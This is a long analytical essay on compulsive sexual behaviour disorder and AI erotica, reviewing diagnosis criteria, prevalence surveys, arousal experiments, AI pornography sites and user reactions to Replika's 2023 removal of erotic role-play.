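Researchers who favour the addiction model rely partly on brain imaging. In the studies that Zhu and colleagues review, sexual cues produced stronger responses in brain regions involved in reward and motivation in people with CSBD than in comparison volunteers, much as drug cues do in people with drug addictions. One experiment found that people with problematic pornography use responded more strongly than others to signals that a sexual picture was coming, but not to the picture itself. That fits a theory of addiction in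 which people come to want something more without liking it more. Compulsive sexual behaviour and addiction can also occur in the same person. In another study, 19.6% of 225 gamblers showed compulsive sexual behaviour.

Other findings in the same review fit the model less well. One group found no difference in the ventral striatum, a region central to reward. Another found an enlarged amygdala, unlike the results for alcohol addiction. A study of the brain's white matter found a pattern closer to obsessive-compulsive disorder. All these studies compared people who already had a problem with people who did not, so a stronger response to cues might have come before the problem or after it. Some experts doubt that compulsive sexual behaviour is a separate condition, and suspect that a diagnosis can hide the depression or anxiety that a person is trying to relieve.

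The label affects what one would expect of a new medium. If CSBD works like a drug addiction, the speed and strength of the reward should matter, so systems that closely match a user's tastes within seconds would be of more concern. If it is mainly a failure of restraint, the ease of acting on an urge matters more, and a phone with ordinary pornography already makes that very easy. Researchers have not tested either prediction on AI erotica.

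### Moral disapproval and the feeling of addiction

WHO's rule about moral distress reflects research on moral incongruence, the distress of acting against one's own beliefs. Grubbs, Perry, Wilt and Reid (2018) pooled studies of pornography users and found that moral disapproval of their own use predicted their belief that they had a problem much better than the amount of use did. Fuss and colleagues draw on that work when they warn that people may call themselves sex addicts without having lost control of their sexual behaviour.

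The evidence is strong on what people believe about themselves but weaker on what is wrong with them. Most of it comes from surveys, which measure correlations, and people who have lost control of the behaviour may come to disapprove of it as a result. The literature also relies heavily on religious samples from the United States. A man in a less religious country might have the same trouble stopping without ever seeing it as a moral matter.

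Moral disapproval can also affect the diagnosis in a way the rule does not prevent. Repeated failure to cut down is one of the four signs, and a person who sees nothing wrong with his habit has no reason to try. Suppose two men watch the same amount of pornography. One has repeatedly tried to stop for religious reasons and gone back each time, while the other has never thought of stopping. Only the first has a record of failed attempts, although the second might have failed just as often if he had tried. A careful clinician would ask the first man what happened during each attempt and how the habit harms his life, apart from causing guilt.

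People may disapprove of AI erotica and pornography to different degrees. Some might feel less guilty about AI erotica because no performer took part in it. Others might find sexual chat with a bot more shameful than watching a video, or consider an affair with a character unfaithful while excusing pornography. Users of one medium could therefore report more distress than users of the other because of these attitudes, even if both groups had equal control over their behaviour.

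### Do clinicians apply it correctly?

Fuss and colleagues report a WHO field study that tested the diagnosis with clinicians between November 2018 and April 2021. The 1,090 participants, mostly doctors and psychologists, belonged to a network that helps WHO with such studies. The researchers randomly gave each participant either the ICD-11 guidance or the older ICD-10 guidance, and asked them to diagnose two written cases based on real patients. Outside experts had agreed on the correct diagnoses.

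Clinicians recognised typical CSBD well. In one comparison, 87% of those using the ICD-11 guidance diagnosed it correctly, against 59% of those using the nearest ICD-10 category, "excessive sexual drive". When the same case appeared alongside a patient with mania, 98% of those using ICD-11 diagnosed it correctly. Another case described a man who lost control only when he took crystal methamphetamine, and 90% of those using ICD-11 recognised that his main problem was drug dependence.

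The clinicians did much worse with a patient who had no disorder. He had a strong sex drive, was distressed about it and called himself a "sex addict", but showed no pattern of failing to control his behaviour. Only half of the 52 clinicians using the ICD-11 guidance correctly gave no diagnosis, compared with 39% of those using ICD-10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Clinicians with the ICD-11 guidance were more accurate about heavy gamers (79%) and frequent gamblers (73%) who had no disorder than about the self-described sex addict. They may judge sex more harshly than gaming or gambling. But the sex addict case included marked distress, which would make many clinicians reluctant to give no diagnosis, so the cases aren't directly comparable.

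The error matters because people who worry about their sexual behaviour are the ones who seek help. Suppose 100 people tell a clinic they are sex addicts, of whom 40 have CSBD and 60 resemble the case without a disorder. With the accuracy found in the field study, clinicians would correctly diagnose about 35 of the 40 and wrongly diagnose 30 of the 60. Nearly half of those diagnosed would not have the disorder. Clinicians may do better in a real interview because they can ask further questions, though real patients are also less clear-cut than written cases.

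None of the cases involved a chatbot. A clinician may find it odd when a patient describes a relationship with an AI character, and could easily mistake that oddness for loss of control.

### How common it is

The highest recent estimate from a representative sample comes from the United States, where *Prevalence of Distress Associated With Difficulty Controlling Sexual Urges, Feelings, and Behaviors* (Dickenson, Gleason and colleagues, 2018) found that 8.6% of adults aged 18 to 50 scored above the cut-off on a screening questionnaire, the CSBI-13. Surveys that use the CSBD-19, a newer questionnaire based on ICD-11, produce lower figures. One of these, *Compulsive sexual behavior disorder and paraphilic disorders in a large Brazilian community* (Do Canto, Jordani and colleagues, 2026), found 5.4% at high risk.

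| Survey | Who answered | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dickenson and colleagues | 2,325 US adults aged 18–50, representative | CSBI-13, score of 35 or more | 8.6% (men 10.3%, women 7.0%) |
| Do Canto and colleagues | 5,227 Brazilian adults who followed an online link | CSBD-19, score above 50 | 5.4% (men 8.9%, women 2.9%) |
| International Sex Survey | 82,243 people in 42 countries | CSBD-19 | About 5% |
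| German population survey | 4,633 people | CSBD at any time in life | Men 4.9%, women 3.0% |

Zhu and colleagues report the German and international figures. The International Sex Survey also produced the estimate that 3.2% of people are at risk of problematic pornography use. It makes sense that more people score as at risk on a scale covering all sexual behaviour than on one about pornography.

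Feeling ashamed of one's sexual behaviour raises scores on the CSBI-13, but ICD-11 does not count distress that is purely moral. Dickenson and colleagues did not ask about other causes of distress, such as conflict over sexual orientation, and they think their 8.6% includes many people whose problems fall short of the disorder. The CSBD-19 follows the ICD-11 criteria more closely, with questions on control, salience, relapse, dissatisfaction and negative consequences. But Do Canto and colleagues could not rule out moral incongruence or another disorder either, so their 5.4% is the share of people at risk rather than the share with a diagnosis.

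Screening errors also distort the totals. According to Dickenson and colleagues, the CSBI-13 correctly identifies 72% of people who meet the criteria and 79% of those who do not. If those rates held in the general population, at least 21% of people would score above the cut-off even if nobody had the disorder. Only 8.6% of Americans scored above it. The published accuracy figures therefore can't apply to the general population, so we can't use them to estimate the true number of cases.

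The CSBD-19 has much better published accuracy, but because CSBD is rare, the scale would still produce a fair number of false positives. It identifies 98.5% of people who have CSBD and wrongly flags 0.9% of those who don't. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 30 have CSBD, it would identify nearly all 30 and wrongly flag about 9 others, so roughly a quarter of those above the cut-off would not have the disorder.

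The make-up of the sample also affects the estimate. Women were 58.5% of the Brazilian respondents and scored above the cut-off much less often than men. If the sample had included equal numbers of men and women, with the same rates for each sex, the overall figure would have been 5.9% instead of 5.4%. The researchers recruited through social networks and mailing lists, and people who choose to fill in a sex questionnaire may differ from those who do not. The German figure covers a lifetime and would be lower for the past year.

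Estimates of CSBD prevalence fall between 1.8% and 4.8% in two population studies cited by do Canto and colleagues. That range seems a reasonable guide. The American figure of 8.6% seems better read as the share of adults who are troubled about their sexual self-control, whatever the reason.

### The man with five ChatGPT lovers

One published case shows how the criteria apply to chatbot use. *ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024, *Taiwanese Journal of Psychiatry*) reports it, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) summarises it. The patient was a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no earlier addictions. He gave ChatGPT the looks and personality of a female idol he admired, and role-played with her every day. He kept inventing details and changing her personality, and ended up with five virtual lovers based on the same idol. He spent about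 two hours a day with them.

His sleep and work suffered, and he reported rumination and considerable stress. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the five lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and to leave out any theme of love. He improved gradually over the next ten days, which Vasiliu attributes to conscientious self-management.

| Requirement for CSBD | What the summary contains | Met? |
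|---|---|---|
| Persistent failure to control urges | Daily use, but no failed attempt to stop | Doubtful |
| At least one of the four signs | He carried on while sleep and work suffered | Probably |
| About six months or more | No duration | Unknown |
| Marked distress or impairment | Stress, rumination, poor sleep, effects on work | Yes |
| The behaviour is sexual | Virtual lovers and themes of love, but no mention of sex | Doubtful |

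The case for loss of control is weak. The man agreed to give up five lovers and did so within days, largely by managing himself, so he had not lost control in the way that people with CSBD typically have. But he kept talking to ChatGPT, so his recovery does not show that he could have stopped altogether. Ten days is also too short to rule out a relapse or the ordinary fluctuations of depression.

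It is harder to tell whether the behaviour was sexual. WHO's text refers to sexual urges that lead to sexual behaviour, and on a plain reading, talking to a character about love is not an example of either. If the man wrote sexual scenes or masturbated during the role-play, that part would count. Vasiliu discusses the case under the erotic side of chatbots, but the details he gives are about infatuation. *Hypersexual disorder*, an earlier proposal by the psychiatrist Martin Kafka, covered recurrent sexual fantasies as well as behaviour. A man absorbed in imagining his lovers might have qualified more easily under that wording, if the fantasies were sexual.

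The infatuation also seems to have come first. In Vasiliu's account, the man's feelings for the idol disturbed his sleep and work, and the constant interaction made this worse. The chatbot may well have strengthened those feelings in a way that static material could not, because unlike a photograph, it answered him and let him rewrite the idol's personality. But the case can't show this, since nobody knows how he would have fared with static pornography instead.

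On this evidence he does not have CSBD. He did have a problem, but it probably was not sexual enough for the diagnosis to cover. ICD-11 has no diagnosis for a damaging attachment to a chatbot. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, treat escapist role-play and pseudosocial companionship as separate types of chatbot addiction, but the same evening can include both. A clinician who asked only about sex could miss the non-sexual chatbot use that was keeping the patient awake.

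### A heavier user without a disorder

Ruth, a hypothetical 45-year-old, lives alone and works in a hospital. For two years she has spent three hours on most evenings writing explicit scenes with a chatbot, up to 21 hours a week, compared with about 14 for the Taiwanese patient. Her use is sexual and has lasted long enough for the diagnosis. But she stops at ten before an early shift, and when her sister came to stay for a month, she stopped using the chatbot without much trouble. She enjoys the scenes and doesn't want to cut down.

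Ruth does not have CSBD, because she has control and the habit causes her neither distress nor impairment. She still would not have it if she had grown up believing that such scenes were sinful and felt guilty after each one. Half the clinicians in the field study misdiagnosed a person like that. But if she had begun to miss shifts and had sworn several times to stop, only to go back each time, the same 21 hours could be part of a disorder.

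Ruth may still lose something by spending her evenings this way. She might have joined a choir or met a partner in that time, and she would never know. Marta, the invented woman who gave up five hours a week with her partner for erotic chat, became less satisfied with life, though she never lost control of her behaviour. A survey that counted only cases of CSBD would miss any harm to either woman or to Marta's partner, as well as any benefit Ruth gets from her evenings.

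### Comparing media with a diagnosis that names none

Because CSBD applies to all sexual behaviour, researchers can use the same criteria for people who watch videos and people who chat with an AI, without prejudging either medium. However, a total count of cases does not distinguish between the two groups. Kafka's proposal for hypersexual disorder would have had clinicians record the type of behaviour, such as pornography, telephone sex or cybersex, but the American Psychiatric Association left the disorder out of the DSM-5. ICD-11 took up parts of the idea but has no such list in its definition, and even a list would show only what patients used, not what caused their problems.

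A survey that found more CSBD among chatbot users than among people who use only pornography would not show that chatbots cause more of it, because people who already struggle to control their sexual behaviour may be the first to try a new kind of sexual material. Counting patients in clinics would be less reliable still, since only 14% of people with CSBD in the international survey had sought treatment.

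The scales may also give chat users scores that are too low. For example, one item in the CSBD-19 reads "When I could have sex, everything else became irrelevant." Someone who thinks of role-play as writing, or as time with a companion, may not count it as having sex and may therefore disagree. Pornography users could misread the item in the same way, but few people watch pornography mainly for conversation, so this would probably happen less often.

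A fairer comparison would follow people without CSBD after they take up one medium or the other, and count new cases. If 1% of pornography users and 2% of chat users developed CSBD in a year, researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In the Elon University survey, about 2.4% of internet-using American adults used AI for sexual chat. At that rate, researchers would have to screen almost 100,000 people to find 2,300 chat users.

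Even then, the questionnaire's errors would be about as large as the effect. The CSBD-19 wrongly flags about 0.9% of people without the disorder, or some 21 people in each group, compared with 23 real new cases among the pornography users and 46 among the chat users. Clinicians would have to interview everyone who scored above the cut-off, preferably without knowing which medium each person used, because they so often diagnosed the man who merely called himself a sex addict.

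## Pornography made to order: AI generators compared with ordinary pornography

Following thousands of people until some develop CSBD would be slow and expensive. Cheaper studies have compared aspects of AI and ordinary pornography, such as what AI sites let people order and how people respond to pictures they believe AI made. Tailoring is the feature these studies come closest to testing. People might respond more strongly to pornography they can specify in every detail than to anything in an existing library, or they might find that the library already has something close enough.

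### What the sites let users order

Lapointe, Dubé and colleagues (2025), in *The Present and Future of Adult Entertainment*, examined 36 websites that let visitors generate pornography with AI. The team searched for English phrases such as "AI porn" and kept only the sites that gave users some control over what was generated. Several researchers independently sorted the features described on each site into categories, then counted how many sites had each one.

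| Feature | Sites, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Menus for choosing a character's features | 35 |
| Image generation | 29 |
| Choice of clothing | 27 |
| Choice of body features | 26 |
| Requests in the user's own words | 26 |
| An artificial agent to interact with | 16 |
| Video generation | 15 |

Users had less control over surroundings such as the setting, lighting and weather, with each option available on between 4 and 23 sites.

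Menus were nearly universal partly because the team had already excluded any site that gave users no control. The count also covers only free features, so paying customers may have had more options. It is weak evidence about erotic chat as a whole, because a search for "AI porn" would miss many general companion apps. The sites have probably changed too. In *AI-generated pornography opens new doors—and raises new questions* (Dolan, 2025), Valerie Lapointe said that the team had analysed them about a year earlier and that they might already look quite different.

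Only 16 of the 36 sites offered an agent, meaning a chatbot or virtual partner. According to Dolan, some of these let users set a partner's personality, interests, memories and type of relationship, and talk to the partner by phone. The other 20 sites also provided interactive AI erotica, but without conversation. A user ordered a picture or video, received it and perhaps ordered another.

Many sites also let users share their creations and comment on other people's. Someone who only browses these creations is using static pornography, even if AI made all of them. "AI pornography" therefore covers two quite different activities, generating and browsing, and researchers can't distinguish them by asking only whether people have viewed it.

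### When a library is close enough

Tailoring adds more for users with more particular tastes. Suppose a library holds a million videos and a viewer cares about three features, each with five options. That makes 125 combinations, with an average of 8,000 videos for each. A generator would save this viewer some searching but give him little he couldn't already find.

Now suppose he cares about ten such features. There are nearly ten million combinations, and the library has about one video for every ten of them. He will usually have to compromise, so a generator can give him something the library doesn't. His chances of an exact match in the library are even worse if his tastes are unusual, because real libraries concentrate on popular combinations.

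If tailoring changes the effects of pornography, the change should be largest among people with rare or very specific tastes, so an average across all users could easily hide it.

### The same photographs with a different label

Most experiments on AI pictures test whether it matters that AI made the picture, rather than whether tailoring matters. In *Real is the new sexy*, Marini, Ansani and colleagues (2024) separated what people believe about a picture from how it looks by showing 57 heterosexual volunteers 60 genuine photographs of models in underwear or swimwear and telling them that AI had made some of them. The volunteers rated how much each picture aroused them, from 1 to 6, and separately how real they thought it was.

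Pictures that seemed more real got higher arousal ratings. Among men, the average rose from 2.69 for pictures one standard deviation below average in perceived realness to 3.28 for those one standard deviation above. Among women, it rose from 2.01 to 2.56. But perceived realness explained only about 3% of the variation in arousal. Arousal could also increase perceived realness, because a volunteer who finds a picture arousing may conclude that the person in it is real.

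In the second experiment, Marini and colleagues dealt with that problem by labelling the photographs. Each of 108 new volunteers rated 30 labelled as professional photography and 30 labelled as AI. The researchers report that the AI label lowered arousal. Differences between the pictures could not explain this result, because they switched the labels between volunteers.

However, the averages printed in the same article show the opposite. Men's average arousal was 3.09 for pictures labelled real and 3.33 for pictures labelled AI, and women's averages were 1.96 and 2.17. Most likely, somebody swapped two rows of the table, since the abstract and the text both describe lower arousal under the AI label. But if the mistake is in the analysis, the AI label raised arousal. Until a correction or a new analysis of the data settles this, the second experiment deserves less weight than its good design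 would otherwise justify. Either way, the difference was small, at less than a quarter of a point on a six-point scale.

The instructions for the AI set also said that the bodies did not belong to real individuals, so volunteers may have responded to the absence of a real person rather than to the use of AI. If so, learning that AI wrote an erotic story might put readers off less than learning that AI made a picture, because readers already know that the story's characters don't exist.

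Marini and colleagues suggest that real people are more arousing because a viewer could, in principle, become intimate with them. They wonder whether giving an AI character a name would restore some of the lost arousal. A companion with memory goes much further than a name, since the user can have what feels like a relationship with it. If their explanation is right, the difference in arousal between real and artificial people should shrink as companions become more responsive. They did not test this, and pictures of strangers in underwear provide little evidence about it.

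### AI pictures rated against photographs

*Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women*, the Czech experiment that also recorded how rarely people came across AI pornography, compared different pictures rather than different labels. In it, 604 men and 45 women, all attracted to women, rated 30 nudes. Five were AI-made, five were photographs of women with a fairly natural appearance, and the rest included computer graphics, dolls and Japanese-style cartoons.

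Participants found the AI nudes the most attractive, although they rated the photographs as more realistic. On a five-point scale of pleasantness, the AI nudes averaged about 4.0 and the photographs about 3.5. *Subjective Responses of Gynephilic Men and Women* did not measure arousal, and a person can find a picture attractive without being aroused by it.

The choice of pictures may also have favoured AI. The researchers generated three AI candidates for each figure and kept the best, but chose photographs for their resemblance to a computer-generated model. They then edited the photographs, which may have made them look less natural. With only five pictures of each kind, one or two unusually appealing AI nudes could have raised the AI average. The large number of participants doesn't correct for this, because they all rated the same pictures.

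The two studies are compatible, because AI pictures can look better than photographs and still lose appeal when viewers know that AI made them. Someone who scrolls past an AI picture may find it more attractive without realising that AI made it, but someone who typed the request always knows. For users of generators, then, a picture's better looks have to make up for any disappointment that nobody real is in it.

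### How to test tailoring itself

None of the volunteers in these studies could request a picture to their own taste. Everyone in the Czech study saw the same 30 nudes, and Marini's team assigned the photographs. The results therefore apply only to static AI-made pornography. Tailoring could have a strong effect that neither study would have detected.

A fairly simple experiment could measure how making pictures to order affects viewers' ratings of them. Researchers would ask each volunteer to choose features from a menu, then return a week later to rate three sets of pictures. A generator would make the first set from the volunteer's own choices and the second from another volunteer's. For the third, a researcher would search a library for the photographs that best matched the volunteer's own choices. To keep beliefs about AI from affecting the ratings, the researchers would say only that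 each set might contain both generated pictures and photographs.

If volunteers preferred the first set to the second, that would mean the match to their tastes matters. If they also preferred it to the third, the generator would offer more than a good search does. The preference over the third set should be strongest among people who had asked for rare combinations. Another group could write requests and see the results immediately, which would test whether directing the process adds anything beyond the match.

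Researchers could also infer people's sexual preferences from erotic chat. Pearson and Curtis propose studying the characters people select or create, much as other researchers have used pornography choices as a rough guide to sexual behaviour. A character someone built in detail should reveal more about their tastes than a few menu choices.

### Virtual reality and webcams

Virtual reality and webcam shows already offer some of what an AI companion adds to a picture. Virtual reality gives viewers presence, the feeling of being inside a scene, and a webcam performer responds to them. Static pornography can also feel social. *Sexual Interaction in Digital Contexts and Its Implications for Sexual Health* describes how viewers form parasocial relationships, which are one-sided, with performers who don't know them. Performers encourage these relationships by posting on social media, where they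 seem more approachable. It is therefore better to compare a companion chatbot with a performer the viewer feels attached to than with an anonymous clip.

A virtual-reality film is still static pornography, because the viewer can look around the room but the performers do the same things whatever he does. An experiment could show volunteers the same scene through a headset and on a flat screen, then compare their arousal and sense of presence. If the headset had a much larger effect, that would show how much presence adds when nobody in the scene responds. That result would support claims about immersive AI products, which a few of the generator sites already offered, but not about text chat, where the user sees only words.

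Webcam shows come closer to chat because the performer can answer. In a study reported in PsyPost's *New study sheds light on the psychological complexities of adult webcam viewers*, most of the viewers surveyed said watching made them feel calmer, though most also still thought sex away from the screen was better. One of the researchers, Milrod, said some viewers gained emotionally from non-sexual contact with performers. Many people say they want something similar from a companion.

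These answers are weak evidence against the fear that a responsive partner on a screen will make real sex seem inferior. The viewers were judging their own experience, though, and anyone who had come to prefer the screen might have been less willing to admit it. The survey also had no group who watched only recorded pornography, so it can't show whether the performer's responses made any difference. The calm might have followed orgasm, as it could with a video.

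Webcams and chatbots also differ in who is responding. Researchers could isolate that difference by connecting volunteers to the same chat system and telling half of them that a person was typing. This would extend to conversation the approach Marini's team used with photographs. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards, and some volunteers might be upset to learn that they had confided in software.

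### Adults who use AI pornography and romantic chatbots

*Artificial connections* (Willoughby, Dover and colleagues, 2025) is the main American survey of both AI products. It covered 2,969 adults, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and race, and an extra sample of people under 30. According to PsyPost, respondents said whether they had viewed AI-generated pornography, used a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner, or sought out social media accounts showing idealised AI-made men or women.

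The Institute for Family Studies' *Counterfeit Connections* reports that 19% of respondents had chatted with a simulated partner, and Futurism reports that 13% had watched AI-generated pornography. Both activities were associated with more depressive symptoms, and watching AI pornography also with lower life satisfaction.

Here too, the people who had not used an AI product probably included many who watch ordinary pornography. In a Kinsey Institute (2019) study, half of participants had viewed content on pornography websites.

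The associations also can't show which came first. Imagine 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are depressed. Suppose depressed people are more restless in the evenings, so 20% of them try AI pornography, compared with 10% of the others. That makes 120 users, of whom 40 are depressed, or one in three. Among the 880 non-users, 160 are depressed, or fewer than one in five. A survey would find much more depression among the users even though AI pornography had not made anyone depressed.

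This is plausible because a similar pattern existed before the current chatbots. The Kinsey Institute (2021) found that people with high levels of anxiety or depression were more likely to use "sextech" (sexual technology), and suggested that it might give them temporary relief. An association between depression and AI pornography is therefore not evidence that AI adds a new danger. Loneliness may be different, because lonelier people in the Kinsey study were less likely to use sextech, whereas *Counterfeit Connections* links both companion apps and AI pornography to greater loneliness. Companion apps may attract lonely people in a way that older sexual technology did not, or they may make people lonelier. The studies also used different questions and samples, so the contrast might disappear if one survey asked the same people about all of these technologies.

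A third factor could also cause both the use and the distress. In *Counterfeit Connections*, 42% of users agreed that AI programs were easier to talk to than real people. Someone who has always found conversation difficult might be both lonely and drawn to chatbots as a result.

Surprisingly, Willoughby and colleagues found that religious people and people in committed relationships were more likely to use AI pornography and romantic chat. If religious users disapprove of what they are doing, moral incongruence could account for some of their depression. A more mundane explanation is that some people answer "yes" to every question in online surveys. They would appear to be religious, partnered, depressed users of every product listed, and even a few such respondents can distort results about uncommon behaviour.

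The Wheatley Institute linked the use of AI romantic companions to poorer communication with real partners, and Deseret News (2026) reports that most of these users kept at least part of it secret. Here too, it is unclear which came first. A person who can't talk to his partner might turn to a chatbot, or the chatbot and the secrecy might make it harder to talk. Hiding a pornography habit could do similar damage, so a comparison of the two would have to account for how many users of each keep it secret.

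Adding questions to long-running population surveys would be a cheap way to study this. Some of these surveys have recorded people's mood every year or two since well before AI generators existed. If they included separate questions on ordinary pornography, AI-made pictures, made-to-order pictures and erotic chat, researchers could check whether users of each were already more depressed than non-users before they started, and how much of any later difference was already there. This would not prove what caused later changes in mood.

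### Joi AI's ten testers

No independent trial appears to have compared the long-term effects of interactive AI erotica and static pornography. Döring and colleagues reviewed 88 publications up to mid-2024, and the 36 that dealt with AI pornography mainly covered sexual images of real people made without their consent. A year later, *Experiences with AI-Generated Pornography* (Döring, Le and Miller, 2025) still described the wider range of experiences as under-researched.

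The most direct comparison so far comes from Joi AI, a company that sells erotic companions. Digital Trends reports that the company chose ten "masturbation consultants" from more than 150,000 applicants and paid them $2,000 a month. On a scale of 1 to 10, they rated their satisfaction with four kinds of session.

| Type of session | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Sex toys | 7.60 |
| Pornography | 7.31 |
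| Fantasy | 7.27 |
| Guided by an AI chatbot | 7.22 |

Joi AI concluded that its chatbot was about as satisfying as the alternatives, but Gizmodo's *Masturbation Consultants Gave an AI Startup a Hand* pointed out that every alternative scored higher. Taken at face value, the ratings provide no evidence that adapting to the user made chatbot sessions more satisfying than sessions with pornography.

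But ten people are too few to support either reading. The chatbot and pornography differed by 0.09 points. If the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 points in favour of pornography to 1.0 in favour of the chatbot, so either medium could be clearly better. On the same assumption, a study would need about 2,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.09 points. More sessions with the same ten people would make each person's average more precise but would not show how other people respond.

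The testers were also unusual in that they had applied for a paid job with the company. They were presumably comfortable with the idea and had some reason to please their employer. They knew which product they were rating, and the company had an interest in the result. The company also reported that 45% of the testers felt creatively inspired during a session, a figure that Gizmodo notes is hard to reconcile with a group of ten.

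A larger, independent version of the trial would fix most of these faults, but satisfaction with a session would still be a poor measure of long-term harm. It doesn't show how often people will come back or what they will give up to do so. Daniel, the invented viewer who moved from five hours of pornography a week to eight of erotic chat, might have rated both at 7.3 despite spending three more hours a week on the chat.

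## Replika's removal of erotic role-play in 2023

When a company takes away a system that answers its users, their reactions can help show whether they had become attached to it, which session ratings like those of Joi AI's testers can't do. In February 2023, users of Replika, a companion chatbot, found that it would no longer take part in erotic role-play, and several researchers have studied their reaction. In the same year, Pornhub began blocking access from whole US states, which allows a rough comparison with people who lost access to static pornography.

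### From the Italian order to the fine

Luka, the American company behind Replika, offered basic conversation for free. A subscription, at $19.99 a month, $69.96 a year or $299.99 for life, let users make the companion a partner or spouse and exchange explicit messages with it. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their companion. According to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, users said that advertisements promising sexual content had drawn them to the app.

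On 2 February 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. Within days, Replika companions worldwide were answering sexual messages with lines such as "let's change the subject". Luka gave no warning, according to *Why Replika chatbot stopped flirting with users*, and about a week passed before a Facebook group administrator told members that the company had confirmed the change. On 12 February, Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote that the filters were "here to stay".

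The order may not have been the only cause of the removal. De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as Luka's response to the order, but the order covered only Italian users. The blog post *Replika your money or your wife* (giovanh, 2023) dates the first filtering to January. Kuyda said she didn't see how to make an unfiltered app safe for everyone now that the underlying models were so powerful.

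On 24 March, Luka let only users who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play. Kuyda said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The Italian case took another two years. Garante privacy's press statement of 19 May 2025, *AI*, announced a €5 million fine for Luka. The authority found that, when it issued its order, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. It also found faults in the age check that Luka added later. The authority opened a second inquiry into how Luka used data to develop its AI model. An appeal against the fine was pending at the time of the statement. The findings concern data and age checks, not whether erotic role-play harms adults.

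### 12,793 posts

Reuters' *Limits on erotic roleplay sparks backlash among AI chat app users* quotes McCarroll, a user whose companion B'Lanna began rejecting his advances in early February. "It's like losing a relationship," he said. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* describes users writing eulogies for their chatbot partners and calling the relationships mental health lifelines. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

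Journalists tend to quote the most distressed people, so De Freitas and colleagues collected all 12,793 archived posts, by 3,784 users, from January and February 2023 in the Reddit communities with "replika" in their names. They used software to sort the posts by tone and emotion, and a word list to find mentions of mental health problems, such as "I feel alone".

| | Before the removal | After it |
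|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

Something about the February change clearly upset people, as the negative share of each day's posts rose by about 11 percentage points. The team checked for a seasonal pattern by looking at the same weeks of 2022, when the negative share fell by 1 point. It also fell, by 4 points, around an ordinary update in June 2023.

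Sadness was the most common emotion after the removal, at about 43 posts a day, but its lead over surprise, fear and anger could be due to chance. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts the software had classed as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, and in 40 the users linked it to losing their Replika altogether. "Joyful" posts increased too, but many were jokes, fond memories or ways around the filter.

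These figures describe posts, not people. The 3,784 users who posted are about 0.15% of the 2.5 million active users the paper gives for Replika, and those who didn't mind the change had little reason to write. If filtering did begin in January, some of the "before" posts already came from unhappy users, and the true change was larger. The data stop at the end of February, so they can't show whether the restoration in March made anyone feel better.

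Vasiliu summarises an exploratory qualitative study of how users on a subreddit reacted to the removal. They expressed grief, anger and distress, and many said they had turned to Replika because of loneliness, trauma or unmet needs in their relationships. Vasiliu concludes that erotic role-play, rather than companionship as such, substantially raises the risk of compulsive use. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because everyone on the subreddit was discussing the loss of the same feature and there was no comparison with people who had lost a different one.

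### Imagined losses

De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed Replika users. In the first survey, 101 people recruited through Reddit rated their relationships with eight others, including a stranger and their Replika, for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated Replika above a close friend and below only a close family member. But the respondents felt about as close to colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, and the researchers suggest that these users may be more reclusive than average.

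In a second survey, 120 users imagined that each of seven things had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, they expected to mourn a pet most (75), then Replika (64), and a favourite brand much less (47). They expected to be just as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika (both about 75), but to mourn the app less. They therefore seem to have meant more by "mourning" than annoyance at losing a product.

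The hours users spent with a thing accounted for about 17% of the variation in mourning, and the type of thing accounted for about 6%. Part of the attachment to Replika may therefore come from the time people spend with it. None of the seven things was a pornography site or a collection of videos, which would have been the most useful comparison here.

The team then ran two experiments with users of various companion apps. The first had 320 participants, most of whom thought of their companion as a friend and paid nothing for it. It asked them to imagine an update. Half imagined that the companion stayed the same, and the other half imagined that it turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. Half of each group also read that they could go back to the original version.

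| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The figures are average expected mourning out of 100. Coldness raised expected mourning by about 42 points, although the scenario never mentioned sex. The option to go back reduced mourning for the cold companion, but much of it remained. The option slightly increased mourning for an unchanged companion, perhaps because it made people suspect a change.

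In the second experiment, 302 users imagined an update that improved the companion. Better language skills raised expected mourning only a little, from 14 to 21. Expected mourning was 40 when users read that the companion could now talk with more than 8,000 other users while deeply in love with over 600 of them, although they still rated this companion as technically more capable than the old one.

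De Freitas and colleagues attribute these results to identity discontinuity, the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. People who felt this more strongly also expected to mourn more. But the researchers never varied this feeling separately from the update, so it might be a sign of distress as much as a cause of it. They also changed part of their planned analysis of the first experiment after seeing the results. Participants who had just read that their companion "rejects your attempts to hang out" could guess how the researchers expected them to answer the next questions.

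### Withdrawal, mourning or a customer complaint

Vasiliu likens users' reactions to withdrawal, one of Griffiths's components of addiction, while De Freitas and colleagues interpret them as mourning for a relationship. Alternatively, users may mainly have been angry at losing something they had paid for.

| Reading | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Any equally explicit chatbot brings relief; distress fades within weeks even if nothing replaces the companion |
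| Mourning | A new chatbot brings little relief, but getting the old companion back does; non-sexual changes also hurt |
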